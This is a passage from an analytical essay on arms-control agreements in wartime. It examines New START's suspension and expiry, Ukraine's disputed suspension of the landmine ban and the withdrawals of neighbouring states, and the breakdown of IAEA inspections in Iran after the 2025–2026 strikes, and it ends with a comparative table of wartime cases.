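The simplest explanation is that inspections require active cooperation. A government has to admit officers from a hostile country to its most sensitive bases, which is hard to defend at home when that country is supplying missiles to the government's enemy. A government can keep to a limit without making such a visible concession.

Russia also had little use for more strategic warheads in Ukraine. In *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, Messmer (2026) suggests that Russia later offered to prolong the limits mainly to save money for the war. New START also did not cover some of the nuclear systems Russia was developing. Exceeding the limits would have invited the United States to do the same, whereas stopping inspections put pressure on Washington at less risk. In *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) likewise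 conclude that Russia used arms control as a signal to influence American policy.

Earlier proxy wars did not always have this effect. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was supplying, and flew to Moscow two weeks later to sign the first strategic arms limits. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the US Senate never approved the next agreement, SALT II. Yet both sides broadly kept to its limits, as Kommersant's *Правила Судного дня* reports, until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. The two sides used satellites to verify those agreements and had no on-site inspections to cancel. Both governments were also more willing at the time to keep arms control separate from their other disputes.

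### A suspension the law did not foresee

Russia cited the Vienna Convention's provisions on suspension, while the United States replied that New START itself contained none. The convention allows a party to suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, but sending arms to Ukraine does not breach a limit on American missiles. A fundamental change of circumstances is another possible ground, but a state generally cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party, and Russia had started the war. The International Law Commission's rule that an aggressor may not benefit from suspending a treaty would also count against Russia's suspension, if the rule reflects existing law.

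Even if Russia had been entitled to suspend the treaty, "suspension" would have been an odd word for what it did. For three years it observed one half of the treaty but not the other, until the treaty ended and there was nothing to resume. Russia could have withdrawn lawfully on three months' notice under the supreme-interests clause, but that would have released the United States from the limits. The Fordham International Law Journal's *Treaties in Limbo* argues that the law does not specify how long such a suspension may last or whether it may disable a treaty's central procedures.

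The United States could have replied, like Norland, that the limits lapsed when the inspections stopped, but it chose not to. Dropping the limits would have given Russia a lawful reason to add warheads, which it could probably do quickly by loading stored ones onto existing missiles.

### After the expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reported talks in Abu Dhabi on an informal six-month understanding, but the talks produced no announced agreement. On the day New START expired, Trump called for a better treaty instead. His officials wanted one that also covered Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing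 arsenal, but China refused to join.

Six days later Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This restraint is reciprocal, but no treaty requires it. Each side now has to estimate the other's warhead numbers without inspections, and New START no longer protects the satellites that help with those estimates.

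The United States has made no matching promise. A senior official pointed out in February that the country had warheads in storage that it could deploy. In March the air force tested a Minuteman III missile with more than one re-entry vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test would have been legal under New START, which capped total warheads rather than the number on each missile. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had seen no sign by August that the United States had exceeded the old limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

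In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the hotlines still worked and that Russia would not dismantle the agreements on missile launches and major exercises (Kunitsyna, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). But in September he said there was no dialogue on strategic stability (TASS, *Russia’s dialogue on strategic stability depends solely on US*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

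### The other European agreements

Much of Europe's arms control had decayed before 2022. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, states destroyed more than 50,000 tanks, guns and other heavy weapons, but Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. Russia left Open Skies a year later. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. The war in Ukraine did not cause these earlier failures, but it made repair much less likely. The Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information, remains formally in force, but states have largely stopped carrying it out.

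Baev, Gómez Triana and Marsh (2024), in *The State of Arms Control*, found that adherence to international norms and treaties remained "largely intact" despite the invasion, and that violations still drew diplomatic protests and international attention. This is reasonable evidence that the war had not ended all such restraint, but the paper dates from before New START expired and before five of Russia's and Belarus's neighbours left the landmine ban.

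## The landmine ban during the war in Ukraine

Between December 2025 and February 2026, five of Russia's neighbours, all at peace, left the convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Ukraine could not leave because the convention does not allow a party at war to withdraw, so it announced a suspension instead. The other parties rejected the suspension, but Ukraine now makes and uses the mines.

### A ban without reciprocity

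The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, often called the Ottawa Convention, covers mines that explode when a person touches them or comes near, but not mines designed for vehicles. Under Article 1, a party may "never under any circumstances" use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear land. The convention forbids reservations, so no party could reserve a right to retaliate in kind, as Britain and France had done when they ratified the Geneva Protocol.

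Russia, China, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and the two Koreas never joined the Mine Ban Convention. The convention binds a party even when the enemy never accepted the ban and is using mines against it. It has no general participation clause like those in the Hague rules, under which Russia's absence alone would have released Ukraine from the ban on the first day of the war.

Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. Under paragraph 3, if the party is at war when the notice period ends, its withdrawal cannot take effect before "the end of the armed conflict". A state that gives notice in peacetime therefore remains bound if it is at war from the fifth month into the seventh.

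### How Ukraine came to suspend

Ukraine became a party to the Ottawa Convention in 2006, with more than six million mines in stock. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them, four years before Russia first attacked. But between 2015 and 2020 it got rid of more than two million, while Russian-backed forces were laying mines in the east. Two lawyers in the Ukrainian defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, point out in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that no other party had reduced its stocks during an armed conflict. They add that Ukraine asked the other parties in 2016 and 2018 to address attacks by non-parties on parties, and got no response.

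After its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. Campaigners have long argued that these mines have little military value. According to Zavorotko and Plotnikov, that argument "rings hollow" to Ukrainians, who watched Russian minefields stall Ukraine's offensive. In late 2024 the United States announced that it would supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, which the convention forbids its parties to accept.

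On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal from the landmine convention. Under Article 20 of the convention, withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended, so the foreign ministry chose suspension. Parliament approved it on 15 July with 299 votes from the 334 members present. Ukraine's notice to the UN, sent three days later and reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article. The Ukrainian law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on a fundamental change of circumstances. According to an explanatory note to the bill, Ukraine shared the landmine convention's principles and intended to comply again once the military threat was over.

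Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, just before a three-month period for objections ended. Norway and Colombia followed, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines in the strongest terms, but held that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect.

The parties met in Geneva in December. Ukraine stayed away, as the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes. After negotiations that Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes as challenging, the parties affirmed in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to stay engaged.

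The parties' shared reading of their own treaty carries legal weight, even though their meeting is not a court. However, the finding does not mention Article 62, and the meeting did not address Ukraine's argument, which relied on the general law of treaties rather than any clause in the mine ban.

### Kolb's analysis

Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, notes in *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the convention does not mention suspension. One could argue that a state with a right to withdraw may also take the smaller step of suspending, but the suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, so it could begin only when the war ends. Kolb considers Ukraine's suspension postponed, not void. The distinction makes little practical difference, since Ukraine wanted the suspension only for the war.

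He then goes through the grounds for suspension in the Vienna Convention.

| Ground | Kolb's assessment |
|---|---|
| Consent of all parties | They have not given it |
| Agreement among some of the parties | None exists |
| A later treaty on the same subject | None exists |
| Serious breach by another party | Russia is not a party, and this ground probably excludes humanitarian protections anyway |
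| Temporary impossibility | Complying puts Ukraine at a disadvantage but is not impossible |
| Broken diplomatic relations | The mine ban does not depend on them |
| Fundamental change of circumstances | Open |

To use the last ground, a state must show that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, that the change radically transforms its remaining obligations, and that the parties did not foresee it. Kolb notes that no international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Vienna Convention came into force. (The European Court of Justice, which accepted one over Yugoslavia, was ruling as the European Community's own court.)

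Kolb still thinks Ukraine might have a case, because it may have joined on the unstated condition that it would not have to fight without mines against an enemy that used them. The test is also whether the parties actually foresaw this situation, not whether they could have, and someone would have to prove that they did. Kolb regards the Mine Ban Convention as mainly a disarmament treaty and only partly as law for the battlefield. This helps Ukraine because war can hardly be an unforeseen change for a treaty written for wartime. On this reasoning, Ukraine would have a better claim to suspend the ban on producing mines than the ban on using them, though producing mines would help little if it could not use them.

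Even a good claim would not take effect immediately, because Ukraine would first have to consult the other parties. Kolb therefore concludes that the convention still binds Ukraine for now.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) rejects even this possibility, arguing that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62. If so, Ukraine cited the wrong source, but it could still try to base a suspension on customary international law.

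The American lawyer Duncan Hollis raises a better objection in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The negotiators clearly foresaw that war would tempt parties to leave, and they wrote Article 20(3) to stop them. They also knew that Russia might never join, and it still had not joined when Ukraine ratified in 2005. Ukraine says it relied on the Budapest Memorandum, but it went on destroying its mines for years after Russia broke the memorandum in 2014. Although the scale of the invasion was new, Ukraine had long risked facing a neighbour that used mines. Its case therefore looks weak, although no court seems likely to hear it.

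### What Ukraine did

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that campaigned for the convention, publishes a yearly report on compliance, the Landmine Monitor. The 2025 edition reported only "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, on an unclear scale (Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025)). The November 2026 edition states outright that Ukraine has been "using and producing antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped mines", as quoted in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

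TASS, the Russian state news agency, gives more detail. It has an obvious interest in the subject, but it quotes the Monitor directly. The quoted passages describe evidence emerging since 2024 that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making mines for drones to drop. An organisation called DrukArmy, which claims to take orders from the military, has mass-produced a 3D-printed mine called "Wing" since at least June 2025. Ukrainian forces have also delivered mines by artillery.

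Mine production had therefore started before Ukraine announced its suspension of the landmine ban in July 2025. Ukrainian troops had also reportedly fired mines by rocket around the occupied city of Izium in 2022, and Ukraine said it was investigating those reports. The suspension seems to have been partly an attempt to legalise what was already happening.

Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of mines the most serious violations in the convention's history, but stresses that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. The ban may have restrained Ukraine for a time. Ukraine entered the full-scale war with about 3.3 million mines, yet the best-known reports of Ukrainian use in the first two years concern Izium. But much of the stock was old, so the army may have had practical reasons to leave it in storage.

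Part of the convention still works in Ukraine, even though the country is openly breaking its central ban. Ukraine has continued its mine clearance work under the convention. It submitted an updated clearance plan to the same Geneva meeting that rejected its suspension of the treaty, and it cleared much more land in 2025 than in 2024. This work is in Ukraine's own interest, and foreign donors pay for much of it. According to The National, Ukraine received 28 per cent of all international funding for mine action in 2025.

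Other parties have done little to penalise the violations. In July 2025, Hollis predicted that they would probably tolerate Ukraine's mine use, given its predicament, and try to bring Ukraine back into discussion. In December they did invite Ukraine to a "cooperative dialogue".

### The states that left in time

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Convention on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals, the first in the convention's history, each took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. All five states cited the threat from Russia. The states parties meeting in Geneva regretted the withdrawals but accepted that the five had exercised their right under Article 20.

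Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, The National reports, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. The convention still forbids Ukraine to make the mines it says it needs against an invading army, but does not restrict production in Poland, which has not been invaded.

The rule against withdrawing during a war gives a nervous government a reason to leave early, because one that waits too long may have to fight the whole war under the ban. Since nobody knows when a war will start, the safe course is to leave as soon as one seems possible. Without the rule, Estonia could have waited for an attack, given notice and been free of the ban six months later.

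But Article 20(3) probably explains only part of what happened, because these states would probably have left in peacetime even without it. The convention also bans stockpiling, so a state that wants mines on the first day of a war has to leave well beforehand. Finland, for example, will begin production two years after its withdrawal took effect. Six months' notice during an invasion would also have been too slow for small countries like the Baltic states.

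### The states that stayed or joined

According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the convention still has 162 parties, and 157 of them report that they hold no stockpiled mines. Norway stayed in, although it also borders Russia. Belarus, Russia's ally, stayed in too, and it borders three of the five states that left. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new parties since 2017.

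Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict, so the treaty's bar on withdrawing during a conflict could apply to it almost immediately. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, told reporters that Lebanon had recognised that protecting civilians means upholding the law, "not abandoning it". Lebanon is a useful counter-example to the withdrawals, but its army hardly depends on mines, and the country has spent decades clearing those left by earlier wars. Most of the other parties do not expect a large army to cross their border, so while their membership is good evidence that the withdrawals have not spread, it does little to show what they would do in Finland's position.

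Because Russia is not a party to the convention, the war in Ukraine is limited evidence of how the ban holds up between enemies that have both accepted it. Cambodia and Thailand, which are both parties, fought on their border in 2025. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines that had injured Thai soldiers, which Cambodia denied. The convention's compliance committee took up the matter with both governments, which gave their views at the December meeting. The 2026 Monitor describes mine use in the border area as reported but not yet confirmed. Neither country has withdrawn from the convention or claimed to suspend it.

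### Is the bar worth having?

Kolb worries that strict exit rules may discourage states from joining such conventions, because states fear being bound by a ban that their enemy has never accepted. The 1997 negotiations offer some support for this. The United States asked for a right to withdraw if its supreme national interests were at stake, did not get it, and did not sign. But it also wanted an exception for Korea and a different definition of a mine, so the terms of the ban might well have kept it out even with that right. Practically every state has joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which restrict withdrawal in a similar way, though protection for their own captured and wounded soldiers gives states another reason to join.

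The main argument for barring withdrawal during a war is that a ban on using a weapon is most valuable then. Norwegian People's Aid warned that accepting Ukraine's suspension would have opened "a back door" for states to drop their obligations in wartime. Allowing withdrawal on the ordinary six months' notice would have had the same effect, because Ukraine could have given notice in July 2025 and lawfully started producing landmines the following January.

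Although the bar did not prevent that production, it left Ukraine with a legal claim that several friendly governments rejected and a continuing duty to destroy its stocks and clear its land. Ukraine will also not have to ratify the convention again after the war, whereas Poland and Finland will have to rejoin, perhaps with millions of new mines to destroy.

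## Nuclear inspections in Iran during the wars of 2025 and 2026

Unlike Ukraine, which could not lawfully leave the landmine ban in the middle of a war, Iran could give three months' notice and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids it to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran has stayed in the treaty, although Israel and the United States have attacked its nuclear sites in two wars since June 2025, citing the danger of an Iranian bomb. But inspectors have not been able to check Iran's most dangerous nuclear material since the first attack.

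### The bargain and the way out

The NPT allows the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including the United States, to keep them for now, but obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Iran has been a party since the treaty took effect in 1970. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, never joined.

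States without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The state declares its facilities and material. Inspectors measure the material, and they seal containers and install cameras so that they do not have to recount everything at each visit. The IAEA calls an unbroken record of the material "continuity of knowledge".

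Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe those events, but it can leave even if they reject its reasons. Its safeguards agreement ends when it leaves the treaty.

Only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and revived it in 2003, claiming that it had only one more day to wait. The other parties never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

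### What inspectors could see before June 2025

Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted extra monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. Iran ended the extra monitoring in February 2021 and had the deal's monitoring cameras removed in June 2022. As a result, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran was making, and it does not expect to recover that information.

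Ordinary safeguards continued, however. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records visits to the enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The first Israeli strikes came on 13 June.

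Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bombs typically need about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the strikes began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The stock had grown by 32 kg in the previous four weeks.

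The IAEA also had an older dispute with Iran over nuclear material and activities at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate on this since 2019. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* agreed that Iran had clearly broken its obligations, but noted that the IAEA had found no evidence of a current illicit programme. On the day of the board's vote, Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the strikes began first.

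### From the first strikes to the second war

Israel attacked nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow on 22 June. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the strikes had extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz and probably done very significant damage at Fordow. The strikes also damaged several plants at Isfahan.

The IAEA, with Iran's agreement, stopped inspections when the attacks began. By the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

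On 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Inspectors returned to undamaged facilities. Later that month the UN sanctions that Britain, France and Germany had moved to restore in August came back into force, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement. Inspectors had still not entered any of the bombed sites when Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA board passed another resolution demanding information.

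By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power station under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA stopped inspections a second time. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026) reports at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between June 2025 and early April 2026.

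### The referral to the Security Council

The most intense fighting ended in April. On 10 June the IAEA board again demanded a full account of Iran's nuclear material. A week later Pezeshkian and President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on ending the war. According to the Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the memorandum left the question of what to do with the enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as one possibility. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum dead.

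On 9 September the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that the board had a duty to report the non-compliance it had found in June 2025 and had delayed doing so for more than a year (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). That same week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

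The last such referral, in 2006, led to years of UN sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that this one is unlikely to do the same, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto Council action. Both countries also maintain that the Council's authority over the issue expired in October 2025.

### Three layers

By early December 2026 the war had no settlement, and Iran's obligations were in very different states.

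| Obligation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NPT membership | Continues, with no notice of withdrawal |
| Not making nuclear weapons | Iran says it complies, but the IAEA cannot confirm this |
| Inspections at Bushehr | Took place in June, September and October 2026 |
| Inspections at other undamaged sites | None since the 2026 war began |
| Inspections at bombed sites | None since June 2025 |
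| Report on material at bombed sites | Overdue since the summer of 2025 |

In March 2026, members of Iran's parliament introduced a fast-track bill to end the first of these obligations by leaving the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a post by Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee: "The NPT has brought us no benefit." He complained that it had not protected Iran from attack. But parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Another bill followed the September referral. Iran's leaders have not decided to leave the treaty. On 23 November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would pass such a law quickly once they did, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.

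An attack on inspected nuclear sites is a very clear example of an extraordinary event, so Iran would have strong grounds for withdrawing from the treaty. It probably stays because it is already keeping inspectors away from the sites that matter while remaining a member, so leaving would bring few further benefits. Withdrawal would also look like a decision to build a bomb, which could provoke another attack and embarrass Russia and China. Iran also benefits from being able to threaten to leave, which it could no longer do after withdrawing.

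### Iran's claim to be complying

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), told the board that his country had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations but was unable to perform them. He cited the rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. He also pointed out that the IAEA had stopped the inspections first. Iran adds that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and that there is no procedure for inspecting bombed facilities.

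Najafi's argument is strong for the weeks of heavy bombing, when the IAEA itself thought inspections too dangerous, but weaker for the rest of the period. Iran could have reported what it knew about its uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building. In the summer of 2026, it also refused inspectors access to the Tehran Research Reactor, which the 2025 strikes had not hit, but admitted them to Bushehr, where the 2026 attacks had come close to the reactor. Danger alone therefore cannot explain where Iran lets inspectors go. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to under 5 per cent, so inspections there reveal little that Iran would want to hide.

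Iranian officials have also treated inspectors' access as something to trade. In September Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. His statement is consistent with Najafi's argument if the agreement ends the threat of attack, but a government using inspections as leverage would probably say the same thing.

### The uranium nobody can count

The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Inspectors should check material of this kind every month, but nobody outside Iran has counted it since then. On the day of the first strikes, Araghchi told Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, but Iran has never explained what they were.

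The IAEA and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of Iran's uranium stock had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran had kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance. In June Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that the material was still there. But 440 kg of uranium would fit in a few trucks, and satellite images cannot show what is inside a container.

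The IAEA also cannot account for about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium or say how many centrifuges Iran has left. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran says attacks hit that plant too. The strikes almost certainly set back any Iranian breakout by wrecking the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody can calculate the new breakout time without knowing how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived.

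The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted any material, but it reported in November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency would make the same finding whether Iran had left every container in place or was secretly building a bomb.

### Did force uphold the treaty?

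Supporters of the strikes argue that inspection had failed. Inspectors had reported Iran's growing stock every quarter, but the board could do little except pass resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that after one such resolution in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 per cent uranium. At the rate of May and June 2025, it was adding enough for another bomb about every five or six weeks. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that Iran's stockpile and its refusal to account for it were the reason for the air strikes. The bombing did stop production at the known plants, which years of resolutions had failed to do.

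However, the inspectors had detected the stock. Governments had failed to agree on what to do about it, and in 2018 the United States had left the agreement that kept it small. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment for peaceful purposes and gives no party the right to enforce the treaty by bombing another. Unlike Britain in 1870, neither the United States nor Israel was the guarantor of any arrangement it claimed to defend, and Israel has never accepted the treaty's restrictions. The IAEA's member states had declared in resolutions that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law.

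Iran argues that the attacks destroyed its reason to accept inspections. It had opened its sites to inspectors for decades, and states with nuclear weapons bombed the sites anyway, the first time one day after the IAEA board voted to criticise Iran. On 29 November 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The complaint is reasonable, but the board had found that Iran had been breaking its side of the bargain since 2019.

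The strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme but left inspectors knowing less about it. Before them, Iran had working enrichment plants and a stock of enriched uranium that inspectors could check, so they would probably have detected a rush for a bomb within weeks. Now Iran has far less known capacity, but it could be hiding what remains. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on whether Iran would have built a bomb, and nobody has shown that it had decided to. Iraq is a discouraging precedent. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under international inspection. Iraq stayed in the NPT but built a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still argue about whether the bombing delayed that programme or accelerated it.

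### Declared sites as a target list

Iran accuses the IAEA of helping its attackers. Grossi has rejected this, saying that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (The National, October 2025). According to Iran's Young Journalists Club, Iran's mission in Vienna argued in November 2026 that the United States, as a member of the IAEA board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use it for further attacks. The mission also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work.

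The choice of targets only partly supports the idea that declaring a site put it in danger. The IAEA confirmed that the June 2025 strikes left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities unaffected. The strikes also destroyed two buildings at Iran's centrifuge workshop at Karaj, even though Iran had kept inspectors out of it since February 2021. The attackers seem to have chosen sites for what they could produce. They also had their own intelligence. Western governments had exposed Fordow in 2009, when Iran was still building it.

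Inspectors can still give an attacker information that satellites cannot, such as which hall holds the best centrifuges or which tunnel holds the uranium. The risk is greatest after a strike, because the first inspection of a bombed site would show what the bombs had missed. Iran therefore has a security reason to keep inspectors out of Fordow even if it has diverted no nuclear material. India and Pakistan reduce this problem by exchanging deliberately vague lists of nuclear sites and promising not to attack the listed sites. Iran gave the IAEA precise information without any such promise from its enemies. Any agreement that requires states to declare valuable facilities could have the same problem, including one on data centres, which also came under attack in the 2026 war.

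### Inspectors in a war zone

An inspection agency has to protect its staff, so it usually withdraws them when bombing starts and then needs the host government's consent to return. By then the government may be angry, afraid of further attacks or aware that it can demand more in return for access. While it negotiates with the agency, the inspection records go out of date. Inspectors can still recount the uranium if Iran presents it to them, but they would struggle to tell whether any missing material was lost under rubble or hidden.

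Inspectors can sometimes stay during a war. The IAEA sent staff to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in September 2022, when Russian troops occupied it and shells were landing nearby, and it kept a team there. But the team's main task was to prevent an accident, which both sides wanted to avoid, and neither side expected its findings to be used as a reason to bomb the plant. In Iran, the inspectors' findings concern the nuclear programme that the war is about.

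Iran is right that nobody had agreed beforehand on how to inspect a bombed enrichment plant. The Cairo agreement was meant to fill that gap, but it came three months after the attacks, when sanctions and new threats could easily undo it. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that returning to the agreement could help with the damaged sites. Iran replied a week later that American threats had removed the conditions for normal inspections.

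## What separates the agreements that held from those that failed

The table compares 16 wartime tests of the agreements described so far. The first four columns after the name cover the four kinds of survival, and the other six cover features that might explain compliance. The "victim" is the state that a breach would harm. A dash means the agreement had no machinery to run. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

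| Case | Legal survival | Compliance in war | Machinery ran | Resumed after | Gain from a breach | Victim could reply in kind | Breach easy to see | Clear line | Meant for wartime | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian neutrality, 1870 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Low | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgian neutrality, 1914–18 | Yes | No | – | No | High | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
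| Swiss neutrality, 1939–45 | Yes | Mostly | – | Yes | Low | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In name |
| Hague gas ban, 1914–18 | Until 1917 | No | – | Yes | Medium | Not at first | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expanding bullets, 1914–18 | Until 1917 | Mostly | – | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gas, Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | – | Yes | Medium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gas, European powers, 1939–45 | Mostly | Mostly | – | Yes | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
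| Gas, Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Yes | No | – | Yes | Medium | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naval building limits, 1939–45 | Suspended | No | Briefly | No | High | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Submarine rule, 1939–45 | Yes | No | – | Yes | High | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1982 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| India–Pakistan nuclear sites, 2025 | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
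| Indus Waters Treaty, 2025–26 | Yes | Mostly | No | Not yet | Medium | No | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| New START, 2022–26 | Disputed | Mostly | No | No | Low | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
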